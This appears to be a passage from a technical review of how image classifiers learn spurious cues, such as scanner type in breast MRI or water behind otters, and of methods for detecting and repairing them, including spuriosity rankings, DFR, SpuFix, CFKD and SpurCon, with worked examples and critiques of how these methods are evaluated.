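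The search for spurious cues starts with the concept that most influences a class's logit. A program then looks for earlier concepts that have a strong weight to that concept but are rarely active with it in images of the class. These images come from three datasets, to reduce the influence of any one of them. The search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had found the same two cues by inspecting images.

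The result is promising, but the paper shows only these two classes. Selecting the concepts required no annotator, but a person still had to look at the pictures that activated each one to recognise graffiti.

The selection rule can also miss spurious cues that often appear with the class, which is a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues call a concept "causal" if it has a strong weight and is often active with the class. Water would meet both conditions for otters, as would rails for trains. The rule can find graffiti because most freight cars have none. It could also wrongly flag a core cue as spurious if photographs seldom show it, as with an otter's teeth.

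### A class with almost no counterexamples

Rankings also have trouble with the most common cues. Suppose a class has 1,000 images and only 5 lack the cue. A detector correctly scores those 5 as clean, but it also misses the cue in 2% of the other 995, or about 20 images. The bottom of the ranking then has about 25 images with similar scores, only 5 of which actually lack the cue.

This can hide a large effect. If a model is 95% accurate with the cue and 35% accurate without it, the true gap is 60 points. On the 25 lowest-ranked images, its expected accuracy is

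0.2 · 35% + 0.8 · 95% = 83%

so the measured gap is only 12 points. For even half of the apparently clean images to be real counterexamples, the detector would have to miss the cue in no more than about 0.5% of the images that show it.

A person could open all 25 images and pick out the 5 in a few minutes. The validation set is less useful, because if the cue is equally common there, a class with 50 validation images has a 78% chance of containing no counterexample.

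Medical images can come close to this extreme, for example when one hospital treats most of the sick patients and uses its own scanner. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) recreates this situation with real breast MRI scans. In both the training and validation sets, every image with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every image without one from a 3-tesla scanner. Won and colleagues report that the two kinds of scan look the same to the eye.

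A ResNet-50 reached 99% accuracy on the validation images but only 52% on a test set from 150 randomly chosen patients. It had learned to classify 1.5-tesla scans as tumours and 3-tesla scans as healthy. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients reached 77 to 82% on the same kind of test. In ten repetitions with different patients, validation accuracy again approached 100% while test accuracy stayed near 50%.

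No ranking of the validation images could have exposed this shortcut, because every tumour image came from the same type of scanner and any order among them would reflect something else. The spurious gap would be close to zero even for a network that relied almost entirely on the scanner, because the network would make almost no errors at either end of the ranking.

A table of scanner type against diagnosis would have revealed the danger before training, but not whether the network would use the cue. Won and colleagues also built sets in which ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery separated the two labels. With these sets, test accuracy was 69 to 77%, much closer to normal, even though they also contained no counterexamples.

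### Looking inside a medical model

When the available images cannot separate a cue from a disease, an auditor can examine the model's internal calculations. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for models that accept both pictures and text. Their method ranks concepts instead of images.

A CLIP-type model first scores a few hundred unlabelled images for each of about 20,000 English words and additional medical terms. For each word k, a linear regression finds the direction v(k) in the audited model's activations that best predicts these scores. The last step measures how a small movement in that direction would change S, the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant":

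importance of concept k = mean over images of (gradient of S) · v(k)

The gradient shows how S responds to a small change in each activation. If moving the activations towards "ruler" makes "malignant" more likely, the auditor can test whether the model relies on rulers by adding them to pictures or removing them.

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on artificial pictures of simple shapes. During training, a spurious feature had a correlation of −0.8 with the label. They reversed this relationship in the audit images. The method correctly found in 92% of 60 trials that the feature lowered the model's score. Correlating the feature with the model's answers gave the right direction in only 18%. A hospital could face a similar reversal if it audited a model on its own patients.

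The method failed for features defined by position, such as left versus right, so it would probably miss a cue like the vertical flip in another part of SpurBreast, whose direction indicated the diagnosis. It also needs access to the model's activations and gradients, which companies often withhold.

Its significance test treats repeated resamplings of the same images as separate measurements, so running more of them can make a tiny effect look significant.

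The regression also has little basis for giving the cue and the disease separate directions if they coincide in every image used for the audit. The auditor still needs some images that have one without the other, but these can come from another hospital or from editing.

### What to record before trusting a ranking

An auditor should record who or what labelled the cue. If people labelled it, the record should include their individual votes as well as the majority label. If a language model or detector labelled it, the record should include the version and the exact wording of the prompt, since either can change the list of cues. Labels taken from scanner data are usually more reliable than labels made by looking at the images.

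The record should also state how many of the lowest-ranked images someone opened and how many of those lacked the cue. "Checked the bottom of the list" is too vague, because it could mean that 45 of 50 images lacked the cue, which is enough to support a comparison, or that only 5 of 25 did, which is not.

Finally, it should name the model that the auditor tested for reliance on the cue, and give the method and result of the test. For the otter class, the result might be the number of predictions that changed when the auditor replaced the water with grass.

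If nobody found a clean image at the bottom of the ranking, the auditor should write "no counterexamples" instead of reporting a gap, because a gap of zero in such a class could come from a model that ignores the cue or from one that uses only the cue.

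## Does retraining on low-ranked images reduce the bias?

Low-ranked images that turn out to show real otters on land can also be used for retraining, because the network's training data had too few of them. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of five networks on low-ranked images and reported that the spurious gap fell below 5 percentage points. Retraining also looks more promising than prompting, since naming the cue in a prompt widened the recognition gap for two of three vision-language models.

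### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that refitting only the last layer is often enough to repair a biased network. A network that relies on backgrounds has usually also learned features of the object, but gives them too little weight in the logits.

The invented otter network shows how new weights can help. With a weight of 1 on its fur unit and 0.8 on its water unit, it gave an otter on a rock a logit of 3, below the marmot logit of 4. With weights of 1.6 and 0.1, the same features give the otter on the rock a logit of 4.8, an otter in a lake 5.1 and an empty lake 0.3, so both otters are now above the marmot logit. Without a fur unit, the network could not have distinguished the otter on the rock from a bare rock with any choice of weights.

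As Delzer and Bender describe it, Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) first trains a network in the ordinary way, then tunes the last layer for a few epochs on a small set of images in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. In the original experiments, this set was a quarter the size of the training set.

The method works better if the network was not already trained on the balanced images. This is likely because large networks memorise the exceptions in their training data, so a waterbird on land from the training set would do little to change the last layer.

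The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a set balanced across its four groups could have at most 224 images. DFR also needs a cue label for every image in the balanced set, and ImageNet has no cue labels.

### The 100 lowest-ranked images of each class

Wang and colleagues suggest that spuriosity rankings could help build balanced sets, but in their own experiment they used only the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes with a known spurious cue. These 35,700 images were 2.8% of the training set. They then tuned the last layers of five ImageNet networks, including ResNets and vision transformers. Some had been trained with labels, some without labels and some adversarially.

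Because the features stay fixed, each image passes through the full network only once, and the tuning took minutes on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues stopped tuning as soon as the spurious gap dropped below 5 points, so that the networks would not adapt too closely to the unusual images. The gaps fell by 10 to 20 points, and validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

Two comparisons show that the choice of images mattered. Tuning on 100 random images from each of the same classes did not close the gap. Tuning on images that the network had originally misclassified, an approach modelled on methods such as Just Train Twice, closed it a little more than random images did but lowered validation accuracy much more. If a class had fewer than 100 misclassified images, random correctly classified ones made up the rest. For example, a class of 1,300 images with a training accuracy of 95% would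 have had only 65 errors, so 35 of the 100 images would have been correctly classified.

Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the misclassified images have wrong labels, whereas low-ranked images differ from typical ones mainly in lacking the cue. Some low-ranked images, such as those of lighters, show the object more clearly than the high-ranked ones. However, mislabelled images can also collect at the bottom of a spuriosity ranking.

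### What low-ranked images can teach the last layer

A closed gap does not imply that the network gives the cue less weight. With the usual training loss, one image changes the weight between unit i and class c by

step size · [y(c) − p(c)] · r(i)

Here y(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, p(c) is the predicted probability of class c, and r(i) is the unit's activation. If the activation is zero, the weight does not change.

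Suppose we train the otter network on the image of the otter on a rock, with a fur activation of 3, a water activation of 0 and a step size of 0.1. If the only classes are otter and marmot, with logits of 3 and 4, the otter probability is about 0.27. The fur weight rises by 0.1 · 0.73 · 3, or about 0.22. The water weight stays at 0.8 because the water activation is 0, so an empty lake still gets an otter logit of 2.4.

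Training on a picture of a marmot in water would lower the water weight. If the picture's otter logit is 2.4 and its marmot logit is 4, the otter probability is about 0.17, and the water weight falls by 0.1 · 0.17 · 3, or about 0.05. DFR's balanced set contains such pictures by design. Tuning on low-ranked images includes them only if water appears in the low-ranked images of some other class. With 357 classes this probably happens for many cues, but the selection doesn't guarantee it.

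In a task with two classes and opposite cues, retraining on low-ranked images can overcorrect. The low-ranked waterbirds are on land and the low-ranked landbirds are on water, so a last layer tuned only on these images could learn to associate water with landbirds, the reverse of the original shortcut. Early stopping guards against this if the measure used to decide when to stop is sound.

### Where the accuracy went

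Before tuning, accuracy rose steeply with spuriosity. Afterwards, the curve was much flatter, partly because the networks had become much less accurate on high-ranked images, such as those of swimming otters.

A rough calculation shows how large this part could be. Suppose a network is 85% accurate on high-ranked images and 65% accurate on low-ranked ones, and that accuracy changes evenly in between, for an average of 75%. If tuning then cuts the gap from 20 points to 5 and lowers the average by 2 points, the new accuracies are 75.5% and 70.5%. Accuracy rises by 5.5 points on the low-ranked images and falls by 9.5 on the high-ranked ones.

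Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on where people will use the network. It is a poor one for sorting holiday photographs of lakes but may be worthwhile for a camera that watches an otter's den. Wang and colleagues accurately describe the result as fairer treatment of images regardless of spuriosity, but most users would also want to know how much of that fairness comes from improved accuracy on low-ranked images.

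### The same neural features chose the lesson and the test

The tuning used 100 images per class, chosen with the spurious units of one adversarially trained network. The same units were used to choose the validation images that define the gap. The tuning also stopped based on the gap, so the final value of just under 5 points is partly a result of the stopping rule. The 1 to 3 points of accuracy lost during tuning are more informative.

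The ranking may sort images by something other than the cue. This is a bigger worry than chance, because each network's gap is averaged over thousands of images. If the low-ranked otter images are mostly close-ups, tuning on them teaches the last layer to recognise close-ups. The gap on the validation images would then shrink, whether or not the network relied less on water.

Wang and colleagues judged their tuned networks only by the gap, accuracy at each rank and overall validation accuracy. A fair test would measure the networks on images that the scoring units did not choose. It could alter only the cue in each photograph, or it could use Spurious ImageNet, whose pictures show the cue without the object and were selected using a different network's components. Those pictures test whether a network predicts the object from the cue alone, which is the error that tuning on low-ranked images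 is least certain to fix.

Some support comes from the BAR experiment of Kappiyath and colleagues, in which a network trained on the images ranked lowest by neural features did far better in unusual settings than one trained on the highest-ranked images. The test photographs came with BAR and were chosen without any ranking. This is good evidence that a network can learn something useful from low-ranked images, but it does not show how much a last layer can learn from them. The experiment also compares the lowest-ranked images with the worst alternative instead of with ordinary training.

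### Selecting images in which the object is clear

Low-ranked tuning needs people to label the spurious units, and some of the selected images may still contain the cue. To avoid both problems, *Spuriosity Rankings for Free*, a 2023 workshop paper by Azizmalayeri, Abbasi and colleagues, ranks images by the class object instead of the cue. The method scores each image by how strongly an open-vocabulary detector, the kind SpurLens uses to find cues, detects the object. It then retrains the last layer on the highest-scoring images. The paper reports that both the ranking and the retraining work on ImageNet.

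The two rankings can select very different pictures. For example, the detector may find an otter floating in a clear lake with a confidence of 0.95 and an otter half hidden behind a log with a confidence of 0.4. This method would then train on the picture of the otter in the lake, while a ranking by spuriosity would select the one of the otter behind the log.

The argument for choosing clear objects follows from Singla and Feizi's formal definition of a spurious cue. When the core cues are in full view, water adds no information about the label, so the network can reduce its loss by using fur alone, though it does not have to. Most of the selected otters still appear with water, which activates the water unit, so under the formula above each of these pictures slightly raises the water weight. The method probably works best when a clear object also fills the frame and leaves little background.

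Ranking images by a detector's score for the class object has an advantage when the class's images are poor. A picture labelled "otter" that contains no otter should get a low score and be left out, whereas a spuriosity ranking could easily place it among the 100 least spurious images. For "puck", the detector would favour the few pictures in which the puck is visible, which are the right ones for retraining a network that has only learned to recognise ice hockey players. An auditor could also combine this score with a detector's score for the cue to select pictures with a clear otter and no water.

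### Subtracting the cue from the logit

*Spurious Features Everywhere* also describes a repair called SpuFix, which needs no retraining. It builds on neural PCA, which splits a class's logit into the average for the class plus the contributions α(l) of separate components. For each component that people have marked as spurious, SpuFix removes the contribution if it is positive:

new logit = old logit − Σ max(α(l), 0), summed over the spurious components of the class

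Suppose the average logit of the hummingbird images is 10 and the strongest other class has a logit of 7 on each picture below. The feeder component is the only spurious one.

| Picture | Feeder component | All other components | Old logit | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty feeder | +3.5 | −4.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Hummingbird at a feeder | +3.5 | +1.0 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| Hummingbird in the open | −0.6 | +1.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

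The network no longer labels the empty feeder "hummingbird", and it still recognises both birds. As the last row shows, SpuFix does not change the component's contribution when a picture has no feeder, because such a picture has less of the cue than the class average and the contribution is already negative. SpuFix can therefore stop the network from labelling an empty lake "otter", but it cannot raise the otter logit for an otter on a rock. It helps with that image only if it lowers the logit of a competing class. Low-ranked tuning instead helps with objects that appear without the cue, so the two repairs could complement each other.

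To use SpuFix on another network, Neuhaus and colleagues first find the matching direction among that network's features, which requires no new labels. For each training image of the class, they take the other network's contributions to the logit, subtract the class mean of each, and multiply the result by the feeder score α from the original network. They add these products over all images and scale the sum to length 1.

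In a small example, four images have feeder scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1. One unit of the other network deviates from its mean by 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and another by 0, 1, −1 and 0. Multiplying each image's score by the unit's deviation and adding the results gives 6 for the first unit and 0 for the second, so the matched direction is the first unit alone, which rises and falls with the feeder score. If a class has several spurious components, their matched directions may overlap, and SpuFix uses a least-squares fit to avoid subtracting the shared part twice.

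On Spurious ImageNet, SpuFix raised the mean AUC of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763, while the model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of the new errors as a good sign, because the object is often not visible in images from classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", and the model's earlier correct answers depended on the cue.

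The effect on stronger networks was much smaller.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B (AugReg) | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, fine-tuned from ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G, pre-trained on a larger collection | 0.919 | 0.925 |

Apart from ResNet-101, the larger networks gained less than 0.03. They had less room to improve, which explains only part of the difference. The repair removed 36% of the adversarially trained network's shortfall from a perfect score, against 21% for VOLO-D5 and 8% for the ConvNeXt-L trained only on the 1,000 classes. The matched directions probably capture the cue less completely than the original components do. Still, the repair hardly changed accuracy for most of these networks, though two ResNet-50s trained on large web collections lost 0.4 points.

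As with low-ranked tuning, the test of SpuFix may not be independent of the method, because the component that SpuFix removes from the hummingbird logit also helped to choose the hummingbird test pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues say they checked and found that the improvement does not depend on how they collected the images.

### When only eight images lack the cue

The experiments above used large networks and large datasets, but hospitals often have neither. To test which repairs still work without them, Delzer and Bender built datasets of 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In one version, 98% of each class has its usual cue, so each of the two minority groups has 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the other version, half the images in one class have the cue and almost none in the other class do, which leaves one minority group of the same size.

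On each of five datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 from random starting weights and then applied five repairs to the same biased network. Two of the datasets contain CelebA faces. In one, a watermark is usually bolder on smiling people, and in the other, gender predicts blond hair. The third contains tissue samples from two hospitals whose stains differ in colour, and the fourth contains artificial pictures of squares. The fifth, used in its natural proportions, has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is a misleading sign of maturity.

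DFR was one of them. Another was Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss. It can also add to each group's loss a constant divided by the square root of the group's size. With a constant of 1, that adds 0.35 for a group of 8 and 0.05 for a group of 392, which pushes the network to fit the small group more closely.

The other three repairs use methods for explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC compares images of one class with and without the cue to find the cue's direction in the network's feature space. It then sets every image's position along that direction to the average for images without the cue. RR-ClArC keeps training the network and penalizes it if a small movement along the same direction changes the output.

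Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) makes new training images. A generator alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher checks what changed. If the generator only made the watermark bolder and the network now answers "smiling", the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" and CFKD adds the picture to the training set. These images fill the groups that were nearly empty. Bender and colleagues found earlier that CFKD can help even when those groups are completely empty, so that neither DFR nor a ranking has any images to select from them.

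Delzer and Bender found that the three explanation-based repairs generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and that CFKD was the most consistent. Earlier comparisons of other methods gave mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes doing as well as the repairs. The new result deserves some caution because Bender also helped develop CFKD. CFKD also gets a different kind of help from the other methods, because a teacher judges every generated picture. In a hospital, an expert could be the teacher, but this would take time. Experiments can use an unbiased model instead, but a hospital that had such a model would not need the repair.

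DFR has difficulty here because it has so few images to retrain on. A balanced set drawn from the training images contains four groups of 8, or 32 images. The last layer of a ResNet-18 takes 512 features, so many different sets of weights fit 32 images perfectly, including some that still use the cue. A network trained from random weights on 800 images may also have learned the core features badly. If so, last-layer retraining lacks the good features it relies on, but that would be little evidence about networks trained on more than a million photographs.

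### Labels from clusters, and settings from two images

All of these repairs except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore ran them twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups. Gender was especially hard because a network can recognize it from hair, make-up, eyebrows and other signs, so the heatmaps do not form clear clusters.

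A small error rate can badly contaminate a tiny group, as it can the bottom of a ranking. If the clustering puts all 8 images without the cue in the minority group but also adds 2% of the 392 images with it, or about 8, then about half of that group contains the cue.

Choosing settings such as the step size or the number of epochs was also unreliable, because the validation set contained so few minority images. Suppose two settings have true accuracies of 70% and 40% on the minority group and do equally well on everything else. With two minority images in the validation set and independent errors, the worse setting scores higher 12% of the time and ties 31% of the time. Many published tests avoid this problem by using validation sets with plenty of minority images, which a hospital with scarce data would not have.

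Delzer and Bender did not test any repair based on rankings, but their design suggests where one would fail. Even with a perfect ranking, at least 92 of the 100 lowest-ranked images in a class would have the cue. Selecting just the lowest 8 would avoid this only if the ranking had almost no errors at the bottom.

The stopping rule would fail too. If only 2 of the 10 lowest-ranked validation images lack the cue, tuning could stop at a measured gap of 5 points when the true gap was still 25. Averaging over 357 ImageNet classes reduces random error, but it does not correct this underestimate in classes where nearly every image shows the cue.

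### Cue labels from ten examples per group

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a few expert-labelled examples to infer which other images contain a cue. Experts pick 10 images for each combination of class and cue, or 40 for a task with two classes and one cue. A pre-trained network, either CLIP or its medical counterpart BiomedCLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers. The method averages these lists over the 20 examples with the cue and over the 20 without it, then gives every other image the cue label of the closer average.

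The inferred labels were reliable for the backgrounds in Waterbirds (AUC 0.954) and for tubes and other devices in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays (0.973), but less so for rulers in ISIC 2020, a set of skin photographs (0.809).

Nadir and colleagues then train a small network on top of the fixed features with a contrastive loss, as Sebra does, but using labels instead of ranks. The loss pulls together images of the same class, most strongly when two images of the same patient differ only in the cue, such as X-rays of one collapsed lung with and without a chest drain. Those pairs get a weight of 4, pairs from the same patient with the same cue get 2, and other pairs from the same class get 1. On an artificial dataset with known cue labels, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% with graded weights and 60.3% with equal weights.

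The table below gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The weighted classifier uses the inferred cue labels to give rare groups more influence.

| Method | Features | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | CLIP or BiomedCLIP | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Weighted linear classifier | CLIP or BiomedCLIP | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| SpurCon | CLIP or BiomedCLIP | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |
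| Just Train Twice | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| DFR | ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 58.6 | 26.9 |

SpurCon has the highest figure on all three datasets, but its lead over DFR and Just Train Twice is hard to interpret because those methods used a different network. The first three rows are a fairer comparison. The weighted linear classifier is a form of last-layer retraining, since it fits one layer to fixed features and compensates for the rare groups. It achieves 95% of SpurCon's improvement over the plain classifier on CheXpert, 90% on ISIC 2020 and 73% on Waterbirds. So refitting one layer achieves most of the improvement when the features are good and the cue labels are roughly correct.

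The figures for skin cancer are the least certain. Cancers make up fewer than 2% of the images, so part of the improvement comes from correcting for a rare class and is unrelated to rulers. The test set has only 27 cancers with a ruler and 88 without. If the 27 are the worst group, SpurCon's lead of 6.4 points over the weighted classifier amounts to fewer than two images.

Errors in the inferred labels also lower worst-group accuracy. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of these labels on ISIC 2020, it fell from 65.0% to 54.7%, below the 58.6% of the weighted classifier with uncorrupted labels. Corrupting 20% of the experts' own labels lowered it less, to 58.9%, probably because averaging over 20 examples reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

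The experts must still find ten images of each rare combination, but the smallest groups in Delzer and Bender's training sets contain only eight. In a larger dataset, a ranking could shorten that search. Experts could look through the lowest-ranked images and skip any that still show the cue, so the ranking would not have to be accurate enough to use without review.
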